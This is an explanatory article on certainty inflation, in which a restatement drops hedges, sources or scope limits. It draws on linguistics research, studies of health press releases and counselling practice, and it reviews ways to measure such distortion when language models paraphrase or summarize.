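# Certainty inflation when language models paraphrase or summarize what users said

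## What does it mean to restate a claim more strongly than it was made?

Certainty inflation occurs when someone passes on a claim and makes it sound more certain than the person who first made it did. People do this, and so do language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Much of what people ask it to do is restatement, meaning writing text meant to convey what someone else said.

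Suppose a user types this to an assistant:

> My doctor said the new drug might be causing the headaches I get when I skip breakfast.

The message has a hedge ("might"), a source ("my doctor said") and a limited scope (only the headaches that come with a missed breakfast). The assistant could later write down what the user said in at least four ways.

| Restatement | What changed |
|---|---|
| The user's doctor said the new drug might be causing the headaches the user gets when skipping breakfast. | Nothing that matters |
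| The user's doctor said the new drug is causing the headaches the user gets when skipping breakfast. | The hedge is gone |
| The new drug might be causing the headaches the user gets when skipping breakfast. | The source is gone |
| The user's doctor said the new drug might be causing the user's headaches. | The limit on scope is gone |

Expressed certainty is how strongly a text commits its author to a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Certainty inflation occurs when a restatement expresses more certainty than the original, such as when "might be causing" becomes "is causing". Certainty deflation occurs when a restatement expresses less certainty than the original, and it is just as much an error. For example, it is dangerous for an assistant to record a user's statement "I'm allergic to penicillin" as "user may be sensitive to penicillin".

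Attribution loss occurs when a restatement omits who made a claim, so that a report reads as a fact. Without "my doctor said", a reader cannot tell whether the claim came from a physician, the user or the assistant. Omitting the source does not always inflate the claim, because readers lose a reason to doubt it if the source was "a guy at the gym" but a reason to believe it if the source was a doctor.

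Scope widening means applying a claim to more people, times or situations than the original did. The restatement in the table's last row keeps the "might", so anyone who only counted hedges would score it as faithful. A restatement can also lose several things at once. "The new drug causes headaches" drops the hedge and any mention of the doctor, the breakfast or the user, yet it still looks like a fair summary of the message.

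How easily a hedge gets lost depends on the kind of restatement. A paraphrase puts the same content into different words at roughly the same length, so there is little reason to drop a "might". A summary has to leave something out, and small words are easy to cut. A reflective summary is a reply that repeats the user's points back to show understanding, so the user is there to object. An assistant's memory is a set of short notes from past conversations, which the software gives to the model in later ones. The memory writer is the model or pipeline step that writes those notes. If the later model sees only the note, it cannot recover a hedge that the memory writer left out.

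### The words that carry commitment

The linguist George Lakoff, who gave hedges their name, described them in *Hedges* (1973) as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was thinking more about categories than about doubt. Psychological experiments had shown that people rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins. Lakoff proposed that "a penguin is a bird" is therefore true to some degree between zero and one, and that hedges act on that degree. On his account, "a chicken is sort of a bird" is true or nearly so, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without question. His list of hedges also included "very" and "really", which strengthen a statement.

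This older sense still matters for restatement. A user who says "I'm sort of vegetarian" may have no doubt about what she eats. Here "sort of" means that the category fits her loosely, so a note reading "user is vegetarian" describes her inaccurately.

Most later work uses "hedge" for a word or phrase that weakens commitment, such as "may", "probably" or "I think". The applied linguist Ken Hyland did much to establish that usage. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, restates his 1998 definition, in which a hedge indicates either that the writer lacks full commitment to the truth of a statement or that the writer prefers not to express that commitment categorically. The second half of the definition includes writers who are quite sure and hedge anyway. Hyland says academics hedge to reflect the actual state of knowledge (as in "X may cause Y"), to protect themselves in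 case the claim fails, and to leave colleagues room to disagree.

Boosters, the opposite of hedges, are words and phrases that strengthen commitment to a claim, such as "clearly", "definitely" or "of course". Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, studied hedges and boosters in 56 research papers and found that their use varied widely between disciplines. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland counted 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words across 240 articles. These figures are for published research, and people chatting with an assistant may hedge much more or much less.

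Deleting a hedge is enough to inflate a claim, even if the restatement adds no booster, because a bare statement already expresses full commitment. Hyland reports that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. The textbooks sounded certain mostly because their writers left out qualifications.

Speakers also signal their commitment to a claim in several less visible ways. Evidential markers such as "reportedly", "I read online" and "my doctor said" show where a claim comes from, and so what kind of support a reader can expect. Someone who says "I saw the leak" is reporting their own observation, while someone who says "I was told about the leak" is relying on another person's account.

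The choice of verb can also strengthen a claim. "Know", "realize" and "discover" are factive, so "the user knows that the drug is causing the headaches" presupposes that the drug is causing them. "Believe", "suspect" and "suggest" are non-factive and leave the question open. A writer who changes "the doctor said" to "the doctor pointed out" for variety also implies that the doctor was right. Models may not track this difference. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Belief in the Machine* that the language models they tested lacked a robust grasp of the fact that knowledge requires truth, though those models are now at least two years old.

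Changing the tense of a claim can broaden it even when every hedge is kept. "I got a headache after taking it" describes one event, while "the user gets headaches after taking it" describes a pattern. Generics are broader still. They make a claim about a whole category without a quantifier such as "all" or "most", as in "the drug helps patients". They also allow exceptions, since "dogs have four legs" is still true if some dogs have three. This makes generics hard to refute and makes it unclear how many people they cover. Someone who reads "the drug causes headaches" can't tell that the claim is based on one person who got headaches from missing breakfast.

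### Doubt or politeness

In "Maybe we could meet at three", "maybe" normally leaves the listener free to refuse a proposal rather than expressing doubt. An assistant can record this as "user proposes meeting at three" without losing anything, but "user is unsure whether a meeting at three is possible" would add uncertainty the speaker didn't express. In "maybe the meeting is at three", the word does express doubt, so restating it as "the meeting is at three" would inflate the speaker's certainty.

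The two uses are often hard to tell apart, even for people. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 people to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in the population. Participants judged whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully, and 17% chose tact for insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. Those who read "possible" deafness as tact thought the doctor had a probability of about 74% in mind, compared with 55% for those who read it as doubt. The 295 participants who read both statements as doubt gave practically the same number for the two conditions.

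A hedge on bad news is especially easy to misread. Someone who mistakes the speaker's real doubt for tact will hear a stronger claim than the speaker made, and may drop the "possibly" in good faith when restating it.

Speakers add to the confusion by sometimes softening what they say. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, told 132 Americans that a friend's second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, or that a friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing their value. The participants picked a phrase to tell the friend, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. In about 42% of cases the reason was tact or fear of blame. In the car scenario, half of those who wanted to be tactful chose a phrase that understated the risk, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform.

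The certainty a person expresses can differ from the certainty they feel. An assistant has only the words, without the tone of voice that helps a listener decide whether "I think" marks a real doubt or just introduces an opinion. When the purpose of a hedge is unclear, keeping it at least leaves the ambiguity for someone else to resolve.

### Truth, calibration and fidelity

Suppose the drug later turns out to have caused the headaches. The note "the user's doctor said the new drug is causing the headaches" is then right about the drug, but it still misreports the doctor, who said "might". A restatement is faithful if it matches what the speaker said, including how firmly they said it, so even a report of a mistaken belief can be accurate.

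Calibration, a third matter, concerns the model's confidence in its own answers. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of reading a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities inside the model matched its accuracy best, and the percentages it stated when asked matched worst. That is useful when the model answers a medical question itself, but it has no bearing on the doctor's "might", which expressed the doctor's confidence. Even a model with perfect knowledge of pharmacology should write "might" when someone asks what the doctor said.

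In the same study, Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to put lower and upper bounds on the confidence that various phrases convey. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to low-certainty phrases than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty ones. With so few raters, the differences between languages need some caution. The width of the ranges suggests that small changes of wording, such as replacing "likely" with "probably", will often make no clear difference, though replacing "might" with "is" is a much bigger change.

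*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models rewrite text, treating expressed certainty as distinct from both factuality and calibration. In one example, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease outright. We can tell that the paraphrase overstated the report without knowing what the patient had.

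Belem and colleagues measure the certainty distortion rate, or CD, which is the share of restatements whose expressed certainty differs from the original in either direction. They also measure the inflation-to-deflation ratio, which is the number of inflated restatements divided by the number of deflated ones. A model that strengthens 20 claims in every 100 and weakens another 20 has a CD of 40% and a ratio of 1, because it often misrepresents the speaker's certainty but inflates it no more often than it deflates it. To score thousands of pairs of original and restated claims, Belem and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that compares texts in place of a human rater.

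### Why users are a special case

Users are the authority on how sure they are, and no outside evidence about a claim can show that a user was surer than she said. Someone who changes a paper's "may cause" to "causes" can at least argue, rightly or wrongly, that later studies have settled the matter, but that defence doesn't apply to a user's "I think". A checker can therefore judge whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the user's message, without knowing whether the claim is true.

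This authority covers only how certain the user is, not how certain the doctor was. The doctor may have said "I doubt it, but I can't rule it out", and the user may have made that sound more certain before writing to the assistant. The assistant cannot know, so it should present the user's version as the user's account of what the doctor said. Users also change their minds. If a user says "might" on Monday and "it's definitely the drug" on Thursday, a note that still says "might" is out of date.

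Models have trouble distinguishing what a user believes from what is true, though the evidence comes from quiz questions rather than restatements. In the basic test, a model is given "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarizes Suzgun and colleagues' results for 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was only 1.6%.

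Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the test with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 percentage points for "I believe" and by 50 for "I vaguely remember", but for "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher on false claims. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% consisted mainly of checking whether X was true, which the question hadn't asked for. On false claims, the answers that followed such fact-checking were right 25% of the time, against 76% for the rest. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for the plain belief verbs, so the models could mostly do the task once it was made clear.

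These errors involve the same confusion of truth with fidelity as certainty inflation, but they are a different problem, and the closed frontier models may do better. Nguyen and Salim say the confusion could do harm in note-taking, among other places, because a model may correct a statement that the user only wanted it to record.

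## How often do people overstate what they pass on?

The rate at which language models overstate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The best human figures come from health research, where a finding usually passes from a journal article to a press release to a news story, so researchers can compare the wording at each step. Research on ordinary conversation describes well how people summarize what others say, but few studies count how often they overstate it.

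### From the journal to the newspaper

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. It counts a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, regardless of whether the article itself was right.

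Coders looked for causal claims drawn from correlations. If people who drink more wine get more cancer, wine may be the cause, but illness may also lead people to drink, or something else may cause both. The coders placed each main claim on a seven-step scale, whose upper steps run from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They also graded advice, from none, through hints and recommendations to doctors, to direct instructions to the public. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, they checked whether the wording implied that the finding was about people. A second coder independently repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

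*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study with 534 press releases from eight prominent journals, including the Lancet, the BMJ and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) returned to the same 20 universities and examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

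| Releases that went further than the article | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Inference from non-human research to humans | 36% | 11% | 21% |

Each percentage covers only the releases where that kind of exaggeration was possible. The 33%, for example, is a share of 182 releases on correlational research.

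Sumner and colleagues suspect that university press releases overstate findings more often than journal releases because universities compete harder for attention. Ignorance of the research is a poor explanation, since scientists help draft most university releases and approve them before they go out. Journals involve scientists less, yet their releases had lower rates of overstatement.

The advice row is the least trustworthy because the coding counts any advice that the article didn't contain as exaggeration, even when it is sensible. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a press officer who describes a study linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease and adds a warning against eating too much of it. The fall in animal-to-human claims probably has a cause specific to Britain. Some press officers had left animals out of their releases to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories,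 but British universities had since begun to sign a pledge to mention animal research openly.

The rate of causal overstatement depends on which differences in wording the coders count. An experiment found that readers don't consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength, although they do see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger than all of these. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the 2011 university releases were recoded to count only the differences readers notice, the rate fell from 33% to 19%. With similar coding, the rate was 28% in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the BMJ study had drawn wide attention to the problem. The publicity may have helped, but the samples were small and the drop could be chance. "About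 a third" is therefore best read as the top of a range of causal rates that goes down to 13%.

These numbers also differ from rates of certainty inflation in two other ways. First, the original scale counted a change from "associated with" to "might increase" as an exaggeration, even though the release added a hedge when it moved from correlation to causation. Second, the coders recorded only upward moves, so the published rates don't reflect releases that weakened an article's claim, for example by turning "causes" into "may cause". These studies therefore can't show how often inflation occurs relative to deflation.

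### Do press releases cause the exaggeration in the news?

In the 2011 university sample, 81% of news stories contained an exaggerated causal claim when the press release had contained one, compared with 18% when it hadn't. The figures were 86% and 10% for inference from non-human research, and 58% and 17% for advice. The gap for causal claims was similar for journal releases (80% and 26%) and in the 2014–15 sample (82% and 16%), but the gap for advice disappeared in the 2014–15 sample.

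Sumner and colleagues warn against concluding that press offices cause the exaggeration in the news, because their own evidence is also correlational. Some journal articles may be easy to exaggerate in a particular way. If a study finds that people who exercise are happier, a press officer might write that exercise improves mood, and so might a journalist who never read the press release.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, addressed the question with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some drafts, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the study design, using "may" or "associated with" for observational research and plain causal wording for experiments. For others, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some drafts got both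 suggestions, and the control drafts got only a harmless synonym change. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. Coders then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which treatment each release had received.

The randomised comparison found very little effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching wording and 52% when they hadn't. That difference was statistically significant, but it came from the press releases that also got a second suggestion, for which 62% of headlines matched. With the wording suggestion alone, 49% matched, slightly below the control group. The stories' main claims and caveats did not differ significantly.

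The trial's treatments barely changed the press releases. Many drafts were already cautious, and the press offices rejected more than half of the suggested headlines. Among headlines on observational research, 76% were cautious in the groups with wording suggestions, compared with 70% in the groups without.

Adams and colleagues also grouped the releases by their final wording, ignoring the random assignment. The gap was then much larger. When the release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. But this comparison isn't randomised, and offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. It is quite plausible that the wording carries over, since journalists work from press releases, but the trial adds only weak support for this.

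When Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal press releases from 2011, they found that 46% of news stories on correlational research included a caveat about the causal claim if the release had one, compared with 10% if it didn't. Even when the release had one, more than half of the stories left it out.

### Overstatement by the original authors

All these studies use the journal article as their baseline, but the article may already overstate its results. Bratton and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of 168 articles based on correlational evidence made causal claims. A press release that repeated one of those claims accurately would not count as exaggerated in any of the studies described so far.

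Scientists also broaden their own results when they summarize them. They study particular people at a particular time, but their abstracts often describe people in general. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist, contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The second is a generic, and a reader can't tell from it that most such studies involve white, middle-class children.

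*Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (DeJesus et al., 2019) analysed nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generics in the summaries of 89% of them, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). The summaries included titles, abstracts and the short highlights that many journals now require, as the team explain in TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate*. Generics were more common in the highlights than in the longer abstracts, which suggests that lack of space is part of the cause. They were about as common in studies with small samples as in studies with large ones. An article counted towards the 89% if its summaries contained even one generic, which is a low threshold.

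Whether a generic overstates a finding depends partly on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed one-sentence research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Psychologists rated the generics about a third of a point lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point lower. So a psychologist can, in good faith, write a generic that the public will take more broadly than she meant.

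Peters and colleagues also asked how best to word a hypothetical finding about a treatment. Only 6% of the human participants chose the unqualified generic, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". Experts and laypeople largely agreed. People seem to dislike generics when they think about them, but psychologists still write them very often.

### Counting changes in both directions

Finding out whether people tend to overstate requires counting understatements too. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) counted both in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, using pairs of texts from SPICED, a dataset that some of them had published in 2022. Each pair consists of a finding from a paper in medicine, psychology, biology or computer science and a matching passage from a news article or tweet, with a score from 1 to 5 for how similar their content is. Belem and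 colleagues later used 397 of the news pairs to test language models.

Wührl and colleagues kept pairs that scored above 4 and removed those that were almost identical. This left 837 pairs, 515 from news and 322 from Twitter, in which both texts reported essentially the same finding and differed mainly in wording. In one pair, the paper reported with confidence that fathers' conversations about weight were associated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The media reported that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The media version widens the scope and turns a correlation into a cause, but "could" makes it less certain than the original.

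The researchers had three people with at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant field rate the certainty of each finding on a four-point scale. Certainty differed between the paper and the media version in 60% of pairs. It rose in about 33%, which leaves about 27% where it fell, so increases were only about 1.2 times as common as decreases. Large shifts occurred at similar rates in both directions. In the media, 15% of the findings that were certain in the paper became uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain.

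Belem and colleagues cite this study, among others, for an estimate that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when reporting them. The estimate is fair, but it leaves out the nearly equal number of findings that they understate.

The 60% figure is probably too high because the raters agreed poorly. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters who disagree that much would often rate two equally certain sentences differently, so some of the apparent changes must be noise. This noise produces shifts in both directions and could hide a stronger lean towards inflation or make a trivial one look real.

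Changes in scope were more one-sided than changes in certainty. In news, 42.5% of the reported findings were more general than the paper's and 28.5% were more specific. In tweets, the figures were 67.4% and 16.5%, a ratio of about four to one. Raters agreed no more closely on scope than on certainty, but random disagreement alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Tweets are very short, and details of who took part in a study are easy to cut.

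Wührl and colleagues also trained classifiers on their labels and ran them on about 107,000 further pairs. The classifiers rated the vast majority of tweets as more certain than the papers. In the hand-labelled sample, certainty rose in only 33% of tweets, the same share as in news. The human ratings deserve more weight, although they are noisy, because the certainty classifier made many mistakes even on the kind of data it was trained for.

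### Summing up someone who can answer back

Researchers rarely get to correct a tweet about their journal article, but a person who is paraphrased in conversation is there and can object at once.

In *Formulations as Conversational Objects* (1979), the sociologists John Heritage and Rod Watson studied formulations, which are turns in which one speaker sums up what another has said or states its upshot, often starting with "so" or "you mean". The speaker keeps part of what the other person said, leaves out the rest and rewords what remains.

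Suppose a friend tells you that she has had headaches since she started a new drug, that she has also been skipping breakfast, and that she doesn't really know what is going on. You reply, "So the drug doesn't agree with you." Your reply leaves out the skipped breakfasts and her doubt, and it treats the drug as the cause when she said only that the headaches began after she started it. This isn't necessarily careless, since any summary has to leave something out.

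The first speaker is also expected to confirm or reject a formulation, which gives conversation a check that press releases lack. The check is imperfect because agreeing is easier than disagreeing. Your friend may say "yeah, I suppose" just to get on with her story, so her "yeah" is weak support if you later tell someone that she blames the drug.

Counsellors use the same device deliberately. In motivational interviewing, a method often used to help people stop smoking or drink less, the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sides of a client's ambivalence as "change talk", what the client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", what the client says in favour of carrying on as before.

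The counsellor responds to both with reflections. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simple reflections, which paraphrase the client's statement, from complex ones, which infer a deeper meaning or emotion. A complex reflection is meant to go beyond the client's words, and the counsellor offers it as a guess for the client to accept or correct.

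William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, advise counsellors in their textbook *Motivational Interviewing* on how strong a reflection should be. If the counsellor slightly understates a feeling, the client tends to go on exploring it. For example, a client who says he is fed up with coughing every morning and hears "it bothers you a bit" will probably explain how much it bothers him. If the counsellor overstates the feeling, the client tends to back away from it and play it down.

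Counsellors can use that second reaction. When a client says that smoking isn't doing him much harm, the counsellor may reply, without sarcasm, that it does him no harm at all. Miller and Rollnick call this an amplified reflection. The client will often qualify the claim ("well, I wouldn't say none") and so begin to argue for quitting. Amplifying change talk, the client's own statements in favour of changing, would backfire. If a client says he might cut down and the counsellor replies that he is determined to quit, the client may back away even from cutting down.

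In an amplified reflection, a counsellor deliberately overstates how certain the client is, which works only because the client is there to correct it. If the counsellor wrote the same overstatement in the client's file, for example "client believes smoking is harmless", it would be an error.

This is clinical guidance, and it doesn't show how often counsellors overstate by accident. The usual measures of counselling don't either. Chen and colleagues scored about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts but recorded only whether a reflection was present. Zhu and colleagues mention two common session scores, the percentage of complex reflections and the ratio of reflections to questions. A counsellor could overstate everything a client said and still score well on both, so neither gives a human rate to compare with a chatbot's reflective summaries.

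## How can a change in expressed certainty be measured?

To find an overstated reflection or memory note, a researcher has to judge whether it expresses more certainty than what the user said. People can do this by hand, as the coders of press releases did, but a study of language models may involve thousands of restatements. Researchers have therefore tried four automatic methods: finding hedges, scoring each text for certainty, checking whether the original supports the restatement, and having a language model compare the two texts.

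Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on scientific papers, news stories and radiology reports. People hedge differently when they type to an assistant, and a "maybe" that is only polite could make any of the four methods give a wrong result.

### Finding hedges and the words they cover

The simplest method is to count the hedges from a list in both the user's text and the model's. If the user wrote that the drug "might be causing" the headaches and the model's note has "is causing", the count falls from one to zero. Better systems also identify which part of the sentence each hedge weakens. Linguists call that part the hedge's scope, which is different from the scope of a claim.

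*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Two linguists independently marked each hedge, the shortest phrase that expresses the doubt, and its scope, the longest stretch of text that the doubt could cover. A third linguist settled their disagreements. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the hedge is "raises the question of", and its scope runs to the end of the sentence, so the doubt covers the diagnosis but not the thickening.

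Counting hedges would miss a bad restatement of that sentence, such as "The patient has cystitis, possibly with mild thickening of the bladder wall". Both versions contain one hedge, but the restatement presents the diagnosis as a fact and casts doubt on what the radiologist saw.

Word lists also produce false alarms, because many hedges have other meanings. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work", but it means "emerge" in a BioScope sentence about fruit fly larvae that appear two days after their siblings. A list that works well for one kind of text can also fail badly on another. BioScope's annotators marked "or" as a hedge in 98% of its uses in radiology reports, where it often separates diagnoses that the radiologist can't choose between, but in only 9% of its uses in biology abstracts.

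The annotators left plain questions unmarked, since a question expresses uncertainty without needing a hedge. In conversation, a hedge counter would therefore find no change if a user asked "Is it the drug?" and the assistant wrote that the drug is causing the headaches, even though the user had claimed nothing.

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports on a competition in which 23 teams built hedge detectors. In the easier task, a system labeled each sentence "certain" or "uncertain". In the harder one, it had to mark each hedge and the exact boundaries of its scope. The organizers used the F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's hits that were right with the share of true cases it found.

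| Task | Best F-score |
|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences in biology papers | 86.4 |
| Uncertain sentences in Wikipedia | 60.2 |
| Exact hedges and scopes in biology papers | 57.3 |

The scope task was strict, since including a stray citation counted as an error. It is also hard for people, as Vincze and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement F-score of only 62.5 on the scopes in full papers.

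The Wikipedia task defined uncertainty differently. Its annotators looked for what Wikipedia's editors call weasel words, such as "some people claim", which suggest that a statement has support without naming a source. Their examples include "clearly" and "obviously", because writers can also use those words in place of a source. A detector trained on these labels may therefore treat boosters as signs of uncertainty, when a measure of certainty inflation needs to count them as signs of certainty.

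These systems are from 2010, and current language models can probably find hedges much better. But even a better hedge detector would miss some changes in certainty, because it locates hedges without measuring their strength. Replacing "possibly" with "probably" makes a claim stronger but leaves the number of hedges the same. Belem and colleagues give an example from repeated paraphrasing of a radiology report. In the original, an opacity "could represent" early pneumonia. In a later version, infiltrates "are suggested by" the image, and later still infiltration "is evidenced by" it. The change from "could represent" to "are suggested by" already strengthened the claim, although both phrases are hedges.

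### Scoring one text at a time

A certainty scorer rates how certain a single text sounds, using a number or a label. To measure a change, a researcher scores the original and the restatement separately and subtracts one score from the other.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, built such scorers from about 2,200 findings in news stories and abstracts. Annotators rated the certainty of each finding on a six-point scale. They also noted whether the text expressed certainty or doubt about six particular aspects:

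- number, as in "approximately 250 individuals"
- extent, as in "mainly composed of agate"
- probability, as in "could possibly cure cancer"
- framing, meaning how the writer presents the finding ("we suspect" or "we conclude")
- condition, as in a cure that works only if the medicine can be made shelf-stable
- suggestion, meaning advice or future action, as in "patients probably need more medicine"

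Overall certainty ratings were much lower when the doubt was about probability or suggestion, but differed little when it was about number or extent. So an assistant probably changes a note's expressed certainty more by dropping "possibly" than by dropping "approximately".

The ratings also show that counting hedges misses much of a sentence's certainty. The number of hedges in a sentence had a correlation of only 0.55 with its rated certainty, where 1 would be a perfect match. One sentence in the data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt without using any word from the hedge list. On held-out sentences, the predictions of a simple model that used only hedge frequencies had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.02). A model that used all the words reached 0.55, and SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific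 papers, reached 0.63.

Pei and Jurgens then applied their SciBERT scorer to 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in a news story about the paper. The news versions were less certain on average, even after controlling for field, journal and sentence length. This result conflicts with the common view that journalists remove scientists' doubts, but it may partly reflect a weakness that Belem and colleagues found in related scorers.

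Belem and colleagues started with 400 scientific findings and had two language models make small edits to each, typically of two to four words. One edit made the finding less certain and another made it more certain, so the researchers knew which way each score should move. They tried the scorers that Pei and Jurgens had trained for separate aspects of certainty. The framing and probability scores changed clearly when a finding became less certain, but the typical change was about zero when it became more certain.

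The reason seems to be that the scores were already near the maximum. The framing scorer gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" a certainty of 0.997 out of 1, and 0.999 after the edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support". Most readers would see a real difference between those two sentences, but the score could rise by at most 0.003.

A scorer based on the ratings that Wührl and colleagues collected had the same problem. Belem and colleagues retrained it because the original wasn't public. On a scale where the largest possible change is 2, the median change was −1.03 for weakened findings and 0.04 for strengthened ones. A much newer model, GPT-5.4-nano, did no better when asked to rate each text's certainty from 0 to 1, and often gave both versions the same number. Belem and colleagues blame the lack of a reference point, because a model given only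 one text has no basis for judging how much more certain a sentence could sound.

A scorer with this flaw will detect deflation more easily than inflation. A language model that strengthened and weakened claims equally often could therefore appear to weaken them more often. The flaw should matter less when the original contains a plain "might", because the score then has room to rise. Pei and Jurgens may have avoided the flaw when they compared news with abstracts, because they used a scorer for overall certainty that Belem and colleagues didn't test in this way.

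### Checking whether the original supports the restatement

Joshua Maynez and colleagues, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), asked people to mark content in one-sentence news summaries that the source article didn't support. They found some in more than 70% of the summaries. A score based on entailment matched the human judgments better than the usual scores, which count shared words.

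The usual lists of summary errors have no obvious category for a lost hedge. FRANK, a benchmark that Artidoro Pagnoni, Vidhisha Balachandran and Yulia Tsvetkov published in 2021, sorts errors into seven types. A summary can get the action, the people or things involved, or the circumstances wrong. It can also use a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, link two statements wrongly, add content that isn't in the article, or be too ungrammatical to understand. An annotator who noticed that "may cause" had become "causes" would have to label it as an error in the action or the circumstances. It would then be counted with other mistakes of that type, so FRANK's counts can't show how common certainty inflation is.

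Entailment is more promising. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. An entailment model takes in the source and the restatement and estimates whether the source entails the restatement, contradicts it or does neither. If the model followed logic perfectly, it would give these results:

| Original | Restatement | Does the original entail it? |
|---|---|---|
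| The drug may cause headaches. | The drug causes headaches. | No |
| The drug causes headaches. | The drug may cause headaches. | Yes |
| My doctor said the drug causes headaches. | The drug causes headaches. | No |
| The drug causes headaches. | The drug definitely causes headaches. | Arguably yes |
| The drug gives me headaches if I skip breakfast. | The drug gives me headaches. | Depends on the reading |

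The first two rows show the main limitation of an entailment check. "The drug causes headaches" entails "the drug may cause headaches", but the reverse doesn't hold, because something that may be true may also be false. The check should therefore flag inflation but pass deflation, such as restating "I'm allergic to penicillin" as "user may be sensitive to penicillin".

Someone who says "may" normally implies that they aren't sure. Listeners hear this, but the entailment check ignores it. The check may also pass a paraphrase that adds a booster such as "definitely", because the word makes a claim more forceful but hardly changes the conditions under which it is true.

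Running the entailment check in reverse, from the restatement to the original, would flag restatements that express less certainty than the original. This could work for a one-sentence paraphrase but not for a summary, which leaves out so much that it almost never entails its source.

A metric that penalizes only contradictions would miss the change from "the drug may cause headaches" to "the drug causes headaches", because the second statement goes beyond the first without contradicting it. To flag the change, the metric has to count any claim the source doesn't entail as an error.

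A single sentence in a long text can hold several claims, so many metrics first split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each make a single point, and then check each one. The message about the headaches contains at least three: the user takes a new drug, the user gets headaches when skipping breakfast, and the doctor said that the drug might be causing those headaches. Splitting makes the error easier to locate, but a language model usually does the splitting. If it writes the third claim as "the drug causes the headaches", it has introduced the error that the metric is supposed to find. If it makes the same change to both texts, comparing them won't reveal the error.

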